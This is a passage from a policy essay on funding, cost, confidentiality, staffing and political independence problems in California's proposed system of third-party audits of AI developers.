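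One of the panel's funding ideas would, oddly, tax oversight itself. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. At a rate of 10 percent, a $1 million audit would cost the developer $100,000 more and a $300,000 audit only $30,000 more, which would make the cheaper audit even more attractive. A levy on revenue could raise the same money without this effect.

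### Costs, secrets and politics

Developers are more likely to object to delay than to fees. If a model would earn $1 billion a month, waiting four weeks for a test postpones almost $1 billion of sales, about a thousand times the price of a $1 million audit. Embedded evaluators can reduce the delay by working while the developer is still training the model. Different rules in each state would add to the cost. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws partly for this reason. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

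Compulsory assignment would make the risk of leaks harder for developers to accept, because they could no longer choose an evaluator they trusted. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools might also summarise documents that a company cannot safely share, though the evaluator would then have to trust the summary. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. A law could also make evaluators liable for leaks they cause.

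The shortage of experts is a good reason to introduce the rules gradually. If California required every developer to have a deep audit next year, evaluators might rush the work or hire people who were not ready. A levy could start before audits become mandatory and pay for training in the meantime.

Political control may be the hardest problem, because most of these safeguards transfer power from developers to the state. An official who can license, assign and pay evaluators could use all three powers against an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this risk is real. Lawmakers could divide the three powers among separate bodies and let evaluators appeal to a court. They could also allow evaluators to be funded by private donations, so that some critics could keep working after losing the state's favour.
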